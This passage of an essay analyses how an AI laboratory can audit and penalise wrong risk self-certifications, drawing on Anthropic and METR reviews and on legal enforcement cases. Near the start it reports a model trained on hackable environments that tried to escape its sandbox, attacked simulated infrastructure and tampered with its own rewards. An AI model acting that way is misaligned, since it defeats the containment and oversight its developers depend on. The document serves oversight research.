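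The freeze covered everything in the production mix, so the finding that over 10% of environments had problems is closer to a population rate than the deficiency rates from risk-based inspections are. If 10% of the hypothetical laboratory's certifications were wrong, it would have 400 wrong certifications a quarter instead of 80, and 200 random audits would find 14 of them. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's 10% includes tasks that were simply broken, which would not necessarily put an experiment in a higher risk class, and excludes flawed environments that the detection systems missed. The finding is another reason to suspect that the laboratory's assumed error rate of 2% is too optimistic, but it doesn't justify using 10% instead.

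Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so dismissed flags are a second place to look for errors. In the screening example above, auditors dismiss 208 of the 236 flags, and 12 of those dismissals (about 6%) are wrong, compared with about 1% of the certifications that the program never flagged. A second reader who rechecks 50 dismissed flags will therefore see about three wrong certifications, while 50 random draws each quarter from the unflagged certifications would include about one every two quarters. Anthropic has responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help if reviewers have time to apply them.

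Missed flags may matter more together than separately. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated during training or could have cheated. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own rewards. The production models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations did not misbehave to the same degree. Training only on flawed environments is an extreme case, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a single wrong dismissal does. But it suggests that an auditor who rates each error as trivial can underestimate their combined effect on a model.

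### When the same setting disables the log

All of these reviews depended on records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the Risk Report in which the usual records were missing. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have passed the traffic on for review.

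An auditor who draws cases from the review log would never have seen this traffic, whatever the selection rate. Counting missing logs as a failure would not have helped either, because that rule applies only to experiments an auditor has already selected. Comparing totals would have helped. If the system that serves the models counts 133 million more exchanges than the review log contains, someone should investigate the difference. A laboratory should also ensure that no single setting can disable both a safeguard and its record. An experiment with a weakened safeguard needs more logging than usual, and its chance of being selected for audit should increase automatically.

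The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could check them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can prevent them. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

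Those 30 clean transcripts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are consistent with up to about 34 bad ones among the 378. The Risk Report also acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. Any such person would have been in the group that staff only sampled. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have taken modest extra work. A laboratory should be wary of any label that both explains suspicious behaviour and reduces scrutiny of it.

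Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. The February report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an audit based on its list of risks would not have covered them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own judgement

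A developer that declares its models below a danger threshold is also self-certifying. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the August report, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, goes further and says that the threshold seems to have been crossed already, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards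 Potential RSI in 2027*.

The published numbers are not enough to settle the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2. The estimate also doesn't directly test the threshold, because researchers were already using AI before October 2025, and the estimate includes models that finished training after July.

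Audits of self-certifications will often find that an experiment "plausibly crossed" a tier boundary, and the laboratory needs to decide in advance how to treat that verdict. If the auditor has to prove that a certification was wrong, doubtful certifications stand, and researchers gain by certifying near the boundary. The alternative is to make the researcher show that the experiment belonged in the lightest tier, so that doubt counts against her. This second rule seems better for moving an experiment to a higher tier, since the worst result is an unnecessary review, but it would be harsh as a basis for penalties.

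METR had reached this kind of verdict before, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concludes that the February edition of Anthropic's report does not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. This is different from finding the claim false. An auditor who cannot tell which data a run used could likewise record the certification as unsupported and ask for evidence.

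The November review also came late. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and its findings appeared about 16 weeks after the date they refer to. By then, according to the Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more models. Small experiments finish sooner than this, so an audit of self-certifications that took 16 weeks could affect only later experiments.

### Who may see the evidence, and who may publish

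Anthropic helped set terms that partly determine what METR's reviews can prove. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

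If a developer can veto reviews, the ones it publishes are weaker evidence, because readers cannot know how many others it blocked. Suppose that four of every ten reviews are critical and the developer vetoes half of those. Even if the remaining eight are published unedited, only two of them are critical, so readers see a rate of 25% instead of 40%.

METR had broader access and better terms for the November work. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and METR interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said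 it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

The reason is serious, and readers still learn METR's conclusion and that much of the evidence behind it is missing. But they have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR says often had several plausible interpretations. METR's separate investigation of the hacking incidents also has broad terms. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

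Most of this conflict disappears inside a laboratory, because internal auditors and researchers can usually see the same evidence. The audited team should be able to correct factual errors but not delete findings. Only the version for outsiders needs redaction, and it could still include the number of audits, the number of findings and the selection rate without revealing research secrets.

### Comprehension audits

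The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would routinely give an outside auditor this kind of access. The people responsible for a piece of research would explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, but would need only reasonable familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can.

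Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure, assuming that auditors recognise every failure they examine. The table adds figures for an audit sensitivity of 70%, in brackets, and a last row for the invented laboratory's 2% error rate.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
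| 25% | 3 (4) | 9 (12) | 17 (24) |
| 10% | 7 (10) | 22 (32) | 44 (64) |
| 5% | 14 (20) | 45 (65) | 90 (130) |
| 2% | 35 (50) | 114 (164) | 228 (327) |

If the failure rate were 2% and an audit had a 70% chance of detecting a failure, the proposed 17 audits a quarter would find a failure in about one of every five quarters. Bodkin and colleagues say auditors need risk cues to detect problems early when failures are less common.

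Auditors would have considerable freedom to choose cases within their budget. They could pick work because it is important or new, because they have not recently audited that part of the organisation, or because few people seem to have looked at it. Reports would list random audits separately from cases auditors chose for their risk. A review board would check whether auditors did as many audits as their budget allowed and whether they neglected any unit.

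Other rules guard against last-minute preparation and favouritism. The auditors study the work before they tell the team, then hold the meeting soon afterwards so that the team has no time to learn what it should already have known. An auditor who contributed to the work or supervised it has to withdraw, and new auditors take over from time to time. These rules would also suit self-certification, although an auditor who works only from logs can finish studying the work without telling anyone.

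One possible risk cue is how much attention people give to code. Bodkin and colleagues studied public GitHub projects from 224 organisations. In June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use. Because both rates fell, the decline may reflect the growing volume of code or undetected AI use as much as any special neglect of AI-written work. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as hints for auditors and do not set a level at which understanding becomes inadequate.

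A short version of the meeting, in which the researcher spends a few minutes explaining a run's configuration, could supplement an audit of certifications. Auditors can tell from logs that a run used the newest model, but not whether the researcher who signed the form knew what her agents had configured. If she can't explain the configuration, she was probably careless, but a detailed and accurate explanation makes it less likely that she got the model's name wrong by accident.

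Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which a failed audit would not require the developer to stop anything. This would be a good way to learn how long audits take and how often auditors disagree. It would reveal less about how people behave under pressure, because they have little reason to hide a gap in their understanding when nothing depends on the result. The independence of outside auditors is also doubtful while there are few AI developers to work for and developers can choose whether to grant access.

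### Internal audit functions

The alternative is an internal audit department that reports to the board. Gomez and colleagues recommend this as a complement to outside evaluation. They argue that assurance at AI developers has mostly addressed narrow technical questions, and that there is little evidence that anyone checks whether the wider organisation's controls work.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, but they can miss failures in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An AI laboratory could similarly have an excellent self-certification policy and a committee to oversee it, but an ineffective firewall.

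Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audits. Employees know the systems and can see secret material without sending it outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but knows less about the technology and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a combination, in which a chief audit executive on the staff plans the audits and brings in specialists where necessary. For self-certification, employees could do the routine checks, while outsiders write the seeded test cases and repeat a sample of the audits.

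At their usual frequency, internal audits would be much too infrequent for a laboratory that runs thousands of short experiments. High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year, and even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues recommend for urgent problems take six to eight weeks. They describe continuous auditing, in which software checks records in nearly real time, as a valuable addition to periodic audits. In such a laboratory, most of the auditing would have to be continuous, and the yearly audit could test whether the software, the list of experiments and the human reviewers are still reliable.

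Staffing remains difficult because Gomez and colleagues call for a cooling-off period before people audit controls they recently designed. In a laboratory with 200 researchers, that could rule out the best-qualified auditors for months. In the meantime, they could audit unrelated teams while outsiders check the systems they built.

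## Legal rules and enforcement cases: consequences for a wrong certification

Once an auditor has confirmed that a certification was wrong, the laboratory has to decide what happens to the person who signed it. In most of the deterrence examples, every researcher faced the same penalty of 20 working days. Legislators usually make the penalty depend on what the signer knew and on how much harm the false statement did or could have done.

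### What the signer knew

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its periodic financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The criminal provision sets no penalty for honest mistakes or carelessness.

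It also does not define the difference between "knowing" and "wilful". Lawyers usually take "wilful" to mean that the person also knew she was breaking the law. One researcher might name the old model on her form because she thinks the newest one makes no difference to the risk, while another does it to avoid a two-week wait. Both would probably say they thought it made no difference. A laboratory would do better to have a single category for deceit and impose a heavier penalty where the motive is clear.

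It can be hard to prove even that someone knew a certification was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of HealthSouth and the first to stand trial under the certification rule, although several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

A rule that punishes only knowingly false certification also favours people who avoid finding out. A researcher who never reads the configuration her agents wrote can truthfully say she did not know it was wrong. The False Claims Act, which the US government uses against people who obtain public money by false statements, avoids this problem by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

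### A score for a system that did not exist

The government used that law against Georgia Tech, whose research corporation signs contracts for work at the university. Defence contractors must assess their own cybersecurity and submit a score, and the government alleged that submitting one was a condition for winning the contracts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the university submitted a score of 98 in December 2020, supposedly for the whole campus. The government alleged that no campus-wide computer system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. It also alleged that the laboratory doing the defence research had run without antivirus tools until December 2021. The 2025 settlement resolved these allegations without a finding of liability.

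An auditor could have exposed such a score by asking which machines it applied to. A self-certification should likewise identify the exact job it covers, so a researcher cannot certify an idealised version of her experiment.

Georgia Tech paid less than 1% of its maximum exposure. Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K* puts the value of the two contracts at about $31.2 million and the possible damages and penalties at more than $90 million. Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes the settlement as far below what people had expected from earlier ones. The government may have had a weak case, since Georgia Tech had argued that its contracts were not subject to the security rules. Whatever the reason for the low payment, a maximum penalty is a poor guide to what people fear. If a laboratory's policy threatens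 dismissal but the last person caught only got a reminder by email, researchers will expect the same treatment.

The case began with a lawsuit that two former members of the university's cybersecurity team filed on the government's behalf, not with a sampled audit. They received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement. Reports from colleagues could also greatly increase detection in the invented laboratory. If auditors detect 3.5% of false certifications and there is an independent 10% chance that a colleague notices and reports one, the combined detection rate is 1 − 0.965 × 0.90, or 13%. Audits alone would need a selection rate of nearly 19% to detect as many.

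The 10% figure is a guess, and the rate would be lower in a team that shares a deadline. Some reports would be mistaken, so an auditor would have to check them. Paying colleagues to report would probably damage trust in a small laboratory, but protecting them from retaliation has few drawbacks.

### Providers who classify their own AI systems

The EU's AI Act has a rule that is closer to self-certification. AI systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or grading exams, normally count as high-risk and carry heavy duties. A provider can avoid these duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the assessment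 to a national authority on request. A system in these areas that profiles people is always high-risk, regardless of its provider's assessment.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* reprints the provision on wrong classifications. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt a classification evaluates the system. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the provider must comply by a set deadline or be fined. But if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements, the provider is liable to a fine even if it then complies.

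It seems right to let honest providers correct their mistakes first, but the rule makes a great deal depend on proving a motive. A provider whose motive nobody can prove only has to do later what it should have done at the start. In the laboratory, let v be the share of detected lies that the laboratory can prove were lies, and suppose that a researcher in the remaining cases only gives back the time she gained. The deterrence condition becomes

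p ≥ g / (g + vF).

With a gain of 3 days and a loss of 20, the detection rate must be 13% if the laboratory can always prove deceit. If it can prove deceit half the time, the required detection rate rises to 23% and the selection rate to 33%. If it can prove deceit in only a quarter of cases, it must select 54% of certifications for audit. A laboratory therefore needs a consequence that does not depend on proving what the researcher intended.

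Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, gives the maximum fine for most breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information as only €7.5 million or 1%, though a provider that misleads an authority to hide a breach could face both fines. A laboratory should instead treat a lie to an auditor as worse than the false certification it protects, because by then the researcher has had time to think, and because the lie makes every later audit less reliable.

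The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the self-classification rule and Article 80 unchanged but requires providers to register less information. Under the earlier wording, preserved in Statewatch's *Annex II*, a provider had to summarise why it considered the system not high-risk and list the EU countries where it offered the system. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows both items as deleted, although the provider must still name the legal condition it relies on.

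Legislators defended the change as more proportionate and noted that authorities can still request the full assessment. Campaigners were relieved that registration survived at all, but argue in EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the shorter entry will make it hard to track systems across countries. Deleting the summary of grounds also makes it harder to choose cases, because authorities may use the database to decide what to check and a weak summary would have been a useful warning sign. A laboratory can keep this warning sign by asking for one sentence of reasons wherever an answer needs judgement. At a minute for each of 4,000 certifications, this would take about eight working days a quarter.

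The amendments strengthened enforcement elsewhere. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order the company to keep documents and impose daily penalties until the company submits to an inspection. The laboratory's hold on experiments with missing logs works similarly, because the delay grows until the researcher produces the evidence.

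Nobody knows yet how authorities will prove that a provider meant to circumvent the rules. The classification rule and the duties that come with it do not apply to these systems until December 2, 2027.

### From a sample to the whole payment

All these rules penalise statements that somebody has examined. The US government has also tried to charge insurers for unexamined statements in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers cover older and disabled people at public expense. The government pays an insurer more for sicker members, so the diagnosis codes the insurer reports affect its income. Auditors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, compare a sample of these codes with medical records.

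*Extrapolation* means applying a sample's error rate to the whole payment. In an example from Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*, CMS has paid $1 billion under a contract, and the records support 95% of the sampled diagnoses. With extrapolation, CMS would recover 5% of the total, or $50 million. If the insurer had 80,000 members and the sample covered 200 of them, CMS would recover about $125,000 by collecting only the overpayments in the sample.

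The larger claim is also much less certain. If the 5% came from 10 errors in 200 independently sampled codes, the exact 95% interval would run from 2.4% to 9%, or from $24 million to $90 million. CMS could allow for this by claiming only the lower figure.

CMS issued a rule in early 2023 that let it extrapolate audit results from a sample of members to a whole plan. Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule* reports that the rule also removed the "fee-for-service adjuster". The adjuster allowed for the unsupported diagnoses that also appear in traditional Medicare's records, which are used to set the payment rates. In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year.

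On September 25, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule and sent the matter back to CMS. The court agreed with Humana, the insurer that brought the case, that CMS had not properly consulted the public before finalising the rule. The decision affects audits of payments from 2018 onwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) reports that the judge did not address the substance of the rule. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on whether extrapolation is fair. CMS appealed on November 21, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025).

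Extrapolation is a weaker deterrent than one would expect from the sums involved. It takes back what the insurer gained but adds no further loss, so F in the deterrence condition is zero and the required detection rate is 100%. An insurer that expected an audit only one year in ten would still profit from inflating its codes. This may be why the plan to audit every contract matters as much as the extrapolation rule.

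Applying the extrapolation used for insurers directly to researchers would be unfair. Someone who files 20 certifications a quarter has about one audited, and if that one is wrong, extrapolation would treat all 20 as wrong. A team has more audits, but still too few for a precise estimate. If 20 audits of a team's 400 certifications find two errors, the estimate is 40 wrong certifications, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 127 even before any correction for errors the audits missed. A penalty for the estimated 40 errors would also fall on team members who made none, whereas an insurer is a single organisation that received all the money.

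The estimate is still a good reason to examine more of the team's certifications. Auditors could check another 60, which would take 30 working days, and penalise people only for errors they find. If the larger sample confirms the higher rate, the manager could lose the power to let new staff self-certify until the rate falls. This consequence applies to the unit, like those in the comprehension-audit proposal, but it is based on a larger sample and does not blame anyone for an unexamined form.

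Laboratory audits can raise a problem similar to the dispute over the adjuster. A team's errors may come from rules so vague that even experienced reviewers disagree, so auditors should compare them with the rest of the laboratory's errors on similar experiments before concluding that the team was careless.

### Lower penalties for people who report themselves

Auditors who select 5% of certifications miss more than 96% of the wrong ones, but the people who filed them often discover the error later and could report it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to Becker's model of crime. They showed that an authority can charge people who confess slightly less than the average penalty they would face if they stayed silent. Offenders then prefer to confess, and since they are hardly better off than before, deterrence barely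 changes. The authority saves the effort of investigating them, and people who dislike risk face a certain small penalty instead of risking a large one.

A researcher in the laboratory has saved 3 days by certifying falsely. If the auditors catch her, she loses those 3 days and 20 more. At a detection rate of 13%, she loses an average of 3 days by staying silent, so she has no reason to stay silent if confessing would lose her slightly less. The laboratory could roughly achieve this by withholding her results until they are reviewed, which would cancel the 3 days she gained with no further penalty.

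At the 3.5% detection rate, she loses only 0.8 days on average by staying silent. To make confession attractive, the laboratory would have to let her keep more than 2 of the 3 days, which would reward anyone who lied and confessed afterwards. A reduced penalty for confessing therefore cannot replace a credible audit, because the threat of the audit determines how much people will give up to avoid it.

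The saved effort is a minor benefit for a laboratory, since one audit takes half a day. The laboratory benefits more from learning about a bad experiment while it can still repair the damage.

The EPA has offered a similar reduction in penalties since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that discovers a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the penalty. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

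Studies of the policy have had mixed results. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures such as inspections, which fits the argument that disclosure depends on the threat of detection. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Short and Toffel, 2011) reported that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. But these companies chose to take part, so the policy may have attracted those that were already improving.

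A laboratory with a similar policy should expect self-reports of out-of-date model names before self-reports of hidden internet connections. A rise in self-reports would be welcome, but it would provide little information about the worst cases.

A lookback gives researchers with a bad record a reason to hide it. They should therefore be able to report everything from the past year at once and keep the discount for all of it. Anything they leave out would count in full if auditors found it later.

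### Reviews without blame

Some organisations promise not to penalise anyone for what a review uncovers. The best argument for this is that managers need information that only the people involved have. If one misconfigured environment has left 40 runs open to the internet, the first researcher to notice can help the laboratory close all 40 connections by reporting it. She may keep quiet if she certified one of those runs herself and expects a penalty.

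Harsh penalties also push researchers to over-classify. Suppose a researcher with a borderline experiment thinks there is a chance r that an auditor would call her certification wrong. At a detection rate of 13% and a loss of 20 days, she certifies unless she is almost sure of being judged wrong. If the loss is 60 days, she sends the experiment to review once r exceeds about 37%. If a tenth of the laboratory's 4,000 certifications are this doubtful, reviewers would get 400 more cases a quarter. At half a day each, these would take twice as long as all the audits.

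Some of those cases should go to review anyway, and rulings before filing could settle many of the others. The bigger problem would be people becoming afraid to self-certify anything unusual, however safe.

The argument against blame-free review is that it barely deters a researcher who cares only about time, because, like extrapolation, it takes back at most what the researcher gained. A promise not to blame anyone also protects liars as well as the honest people who need it, because liars can later explain a lie as a misunderstanding.

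Aviation has a compromise that seems better than either extreme. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within 10 days can avoid a penalty, with some exceptions, but deliberate violations get no such protection. Someone still has to decide which violations were deliberate, so a researcher under a similar rule could not be certain of avoiding a penalty.

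The laboratory can reduce that fear by separating the two inquiries. In the first, an auditor asks what went wrong and how to prevent it, and nobody may use the researcher's answers against her unless she lies. In the second, other people use logs, messages and drafts to decide whether she deceived anyone. This rule would occasionally let a liar escape when the best evidence against her was her own explanation. That seems acceptable, because most wrong certifications are probably mistakes and the laboratory learns little from people who are afraid to talk.

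### A ladder for the invented laboratory

These pieces form a series of steps, from mild consequences that need little proof to severe ones that need a lot. The working times below are assumptions, like the laboratory's other figures.

| Step | When it applies | Proof required | Researcher loses | Other staff spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | every wrong certification | records do not support the form | half a day, plus the wait for review | half a day |
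| Retraining | she did not check, or repeats an honest error | more likely than not | half a day | half a day |
| Lookback over the quarter | she did not check, or there are signs of deceit | more likely than not | very little | 9.5 days |
| No self-certification for a quarter | the lookback finds a pattern, or deceit | more likely than not, on more than one form, or proof of deceit | about 20 days | 10 days |
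| Discipline | a deliberately false answer | clear and convincing | a warning, lost promotion or dismissal | about 15 days |

In the lookback, auditors spend 9.5 days checking the researcher's other 19 certifications. Losing the right to self-certify delays 20 of her experiments by three days each, or 60 days in total. If she can fill two-thirds of that time with other work, she loses 20 days, the same loss used in the deterrence examples. Reviewers spend half a day on each experiment. She could regain the right early after a run of clean reviews, which would use the incentive in Harrington's scheme.

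At 200 random audits a quarter, the laboratory has about 11 findings a year. Suppose that seven are honest mistakes, three come from people who did not check, and one is a lie. If one of the three careless researchers has a pattern of errors, the steps that follow the findings take other staff about 80 days a year, in addition to 400 days of auditing. Lookbacks take 38 of those 80 days. Reviewing a full year of the liar's certifications would add 30 days.

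The fourth step partly solves the problem of proving motive. A researcher who falsifies many forms will usually show a pattern, and the laboratory can take away her right to self-certify without establishing whether she was dishonest or extremely careless. Someone who lies once and claims she forgot to check will often face only correction and retraining.

The ladder of penalties also does little to deter ordinary carelessness. A researcher who fails to check for the first time loses about a day, less than the three-day wait she avoided by not checking. A first penalty harsh enough to deter her would punish tired people as severely as liars. Where software cannot fill in the facts, the laboratory may have to accept some careless errors.

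A researcher who reports herself before an auditor contacts her would face only correction, even if she had lied. This protection should exclude repeat offenders, following the EPA's example. It should also exclude cases where the experiment has already done serious harm, though reporting should still count in her favour.

Penalties should depend more on the risk class the experiment belonged in than on the harm that resulted. Two researchers might falsely certify that their runs had no internet access, and by luck only one of the models attacks a company. Both researchers took the same risk, although the damage determines how much repair the laboratory owes and whom it has to warn. Higher-risk classes also have longer waits, so lying to avoid them saves more time and takes a larger penalty to deter.

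### Standards of proof and appeals

In the earlier example, about one in five findings was still a false alarm after a second reader had confirmed it. That error rate is tolerable when the consequence is half a day of paperwork, but it is far too high to justify dismissing someone. A confirmed finding also does not show whether the person meant to certify wrongly.

Suppose that a pattern, such as a researcher changing an answer after the form rejected it, appears in 90% of lies and 5% of innocent errors. In a laboratory where one wrong certification in five is a lie, a wrong certification with this pattern has an 82% chance of being a lie. In a laboratory where only one in 20 is a lie, the chance is 49%. "Clear and convincing" has no agreed probability, but a panel that required at least 75% could act on the pattern in the first laboratory and would need more evidence in the second. Panels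 that see only suspicious cases will tend to overestimate how common lying is, so they should know what the random audits have found.

Appeals should be more thorough when the consequences are heavier. For correction and retraining, a written objection and a reply from an auditor who did not handle the case would be enough, and the experiment would stay on hold during the appeal. Loss of self-certification justifies a hearing before three people from outside the team, which adds 1.5 person-days of work if each spends half a day. If the suspension begins before the hearing, the laboratory should set a deadline of perhaps a week for the appeal, because a researcher who wins after three months has already served the whole penalty.

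A laboratory should not discipline a researcher for deceit until her appeal is over, since a reversal cannot fully repair her reputation. In the meantime, the laboratory can protect itself by sending her experiments to review. She should see the evidence and have someone to help her, and nobody who chose her certification for audit should sit on the panel. Employment law will set further requirements in many countries.

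Rulings should apply to everyone whose form contains the same question. If a panel decides that a cached copy of a website does not count as internet access, the laboratory should withdraw earlier findings that relied on the opposite view, including those against researchers who never appealed.
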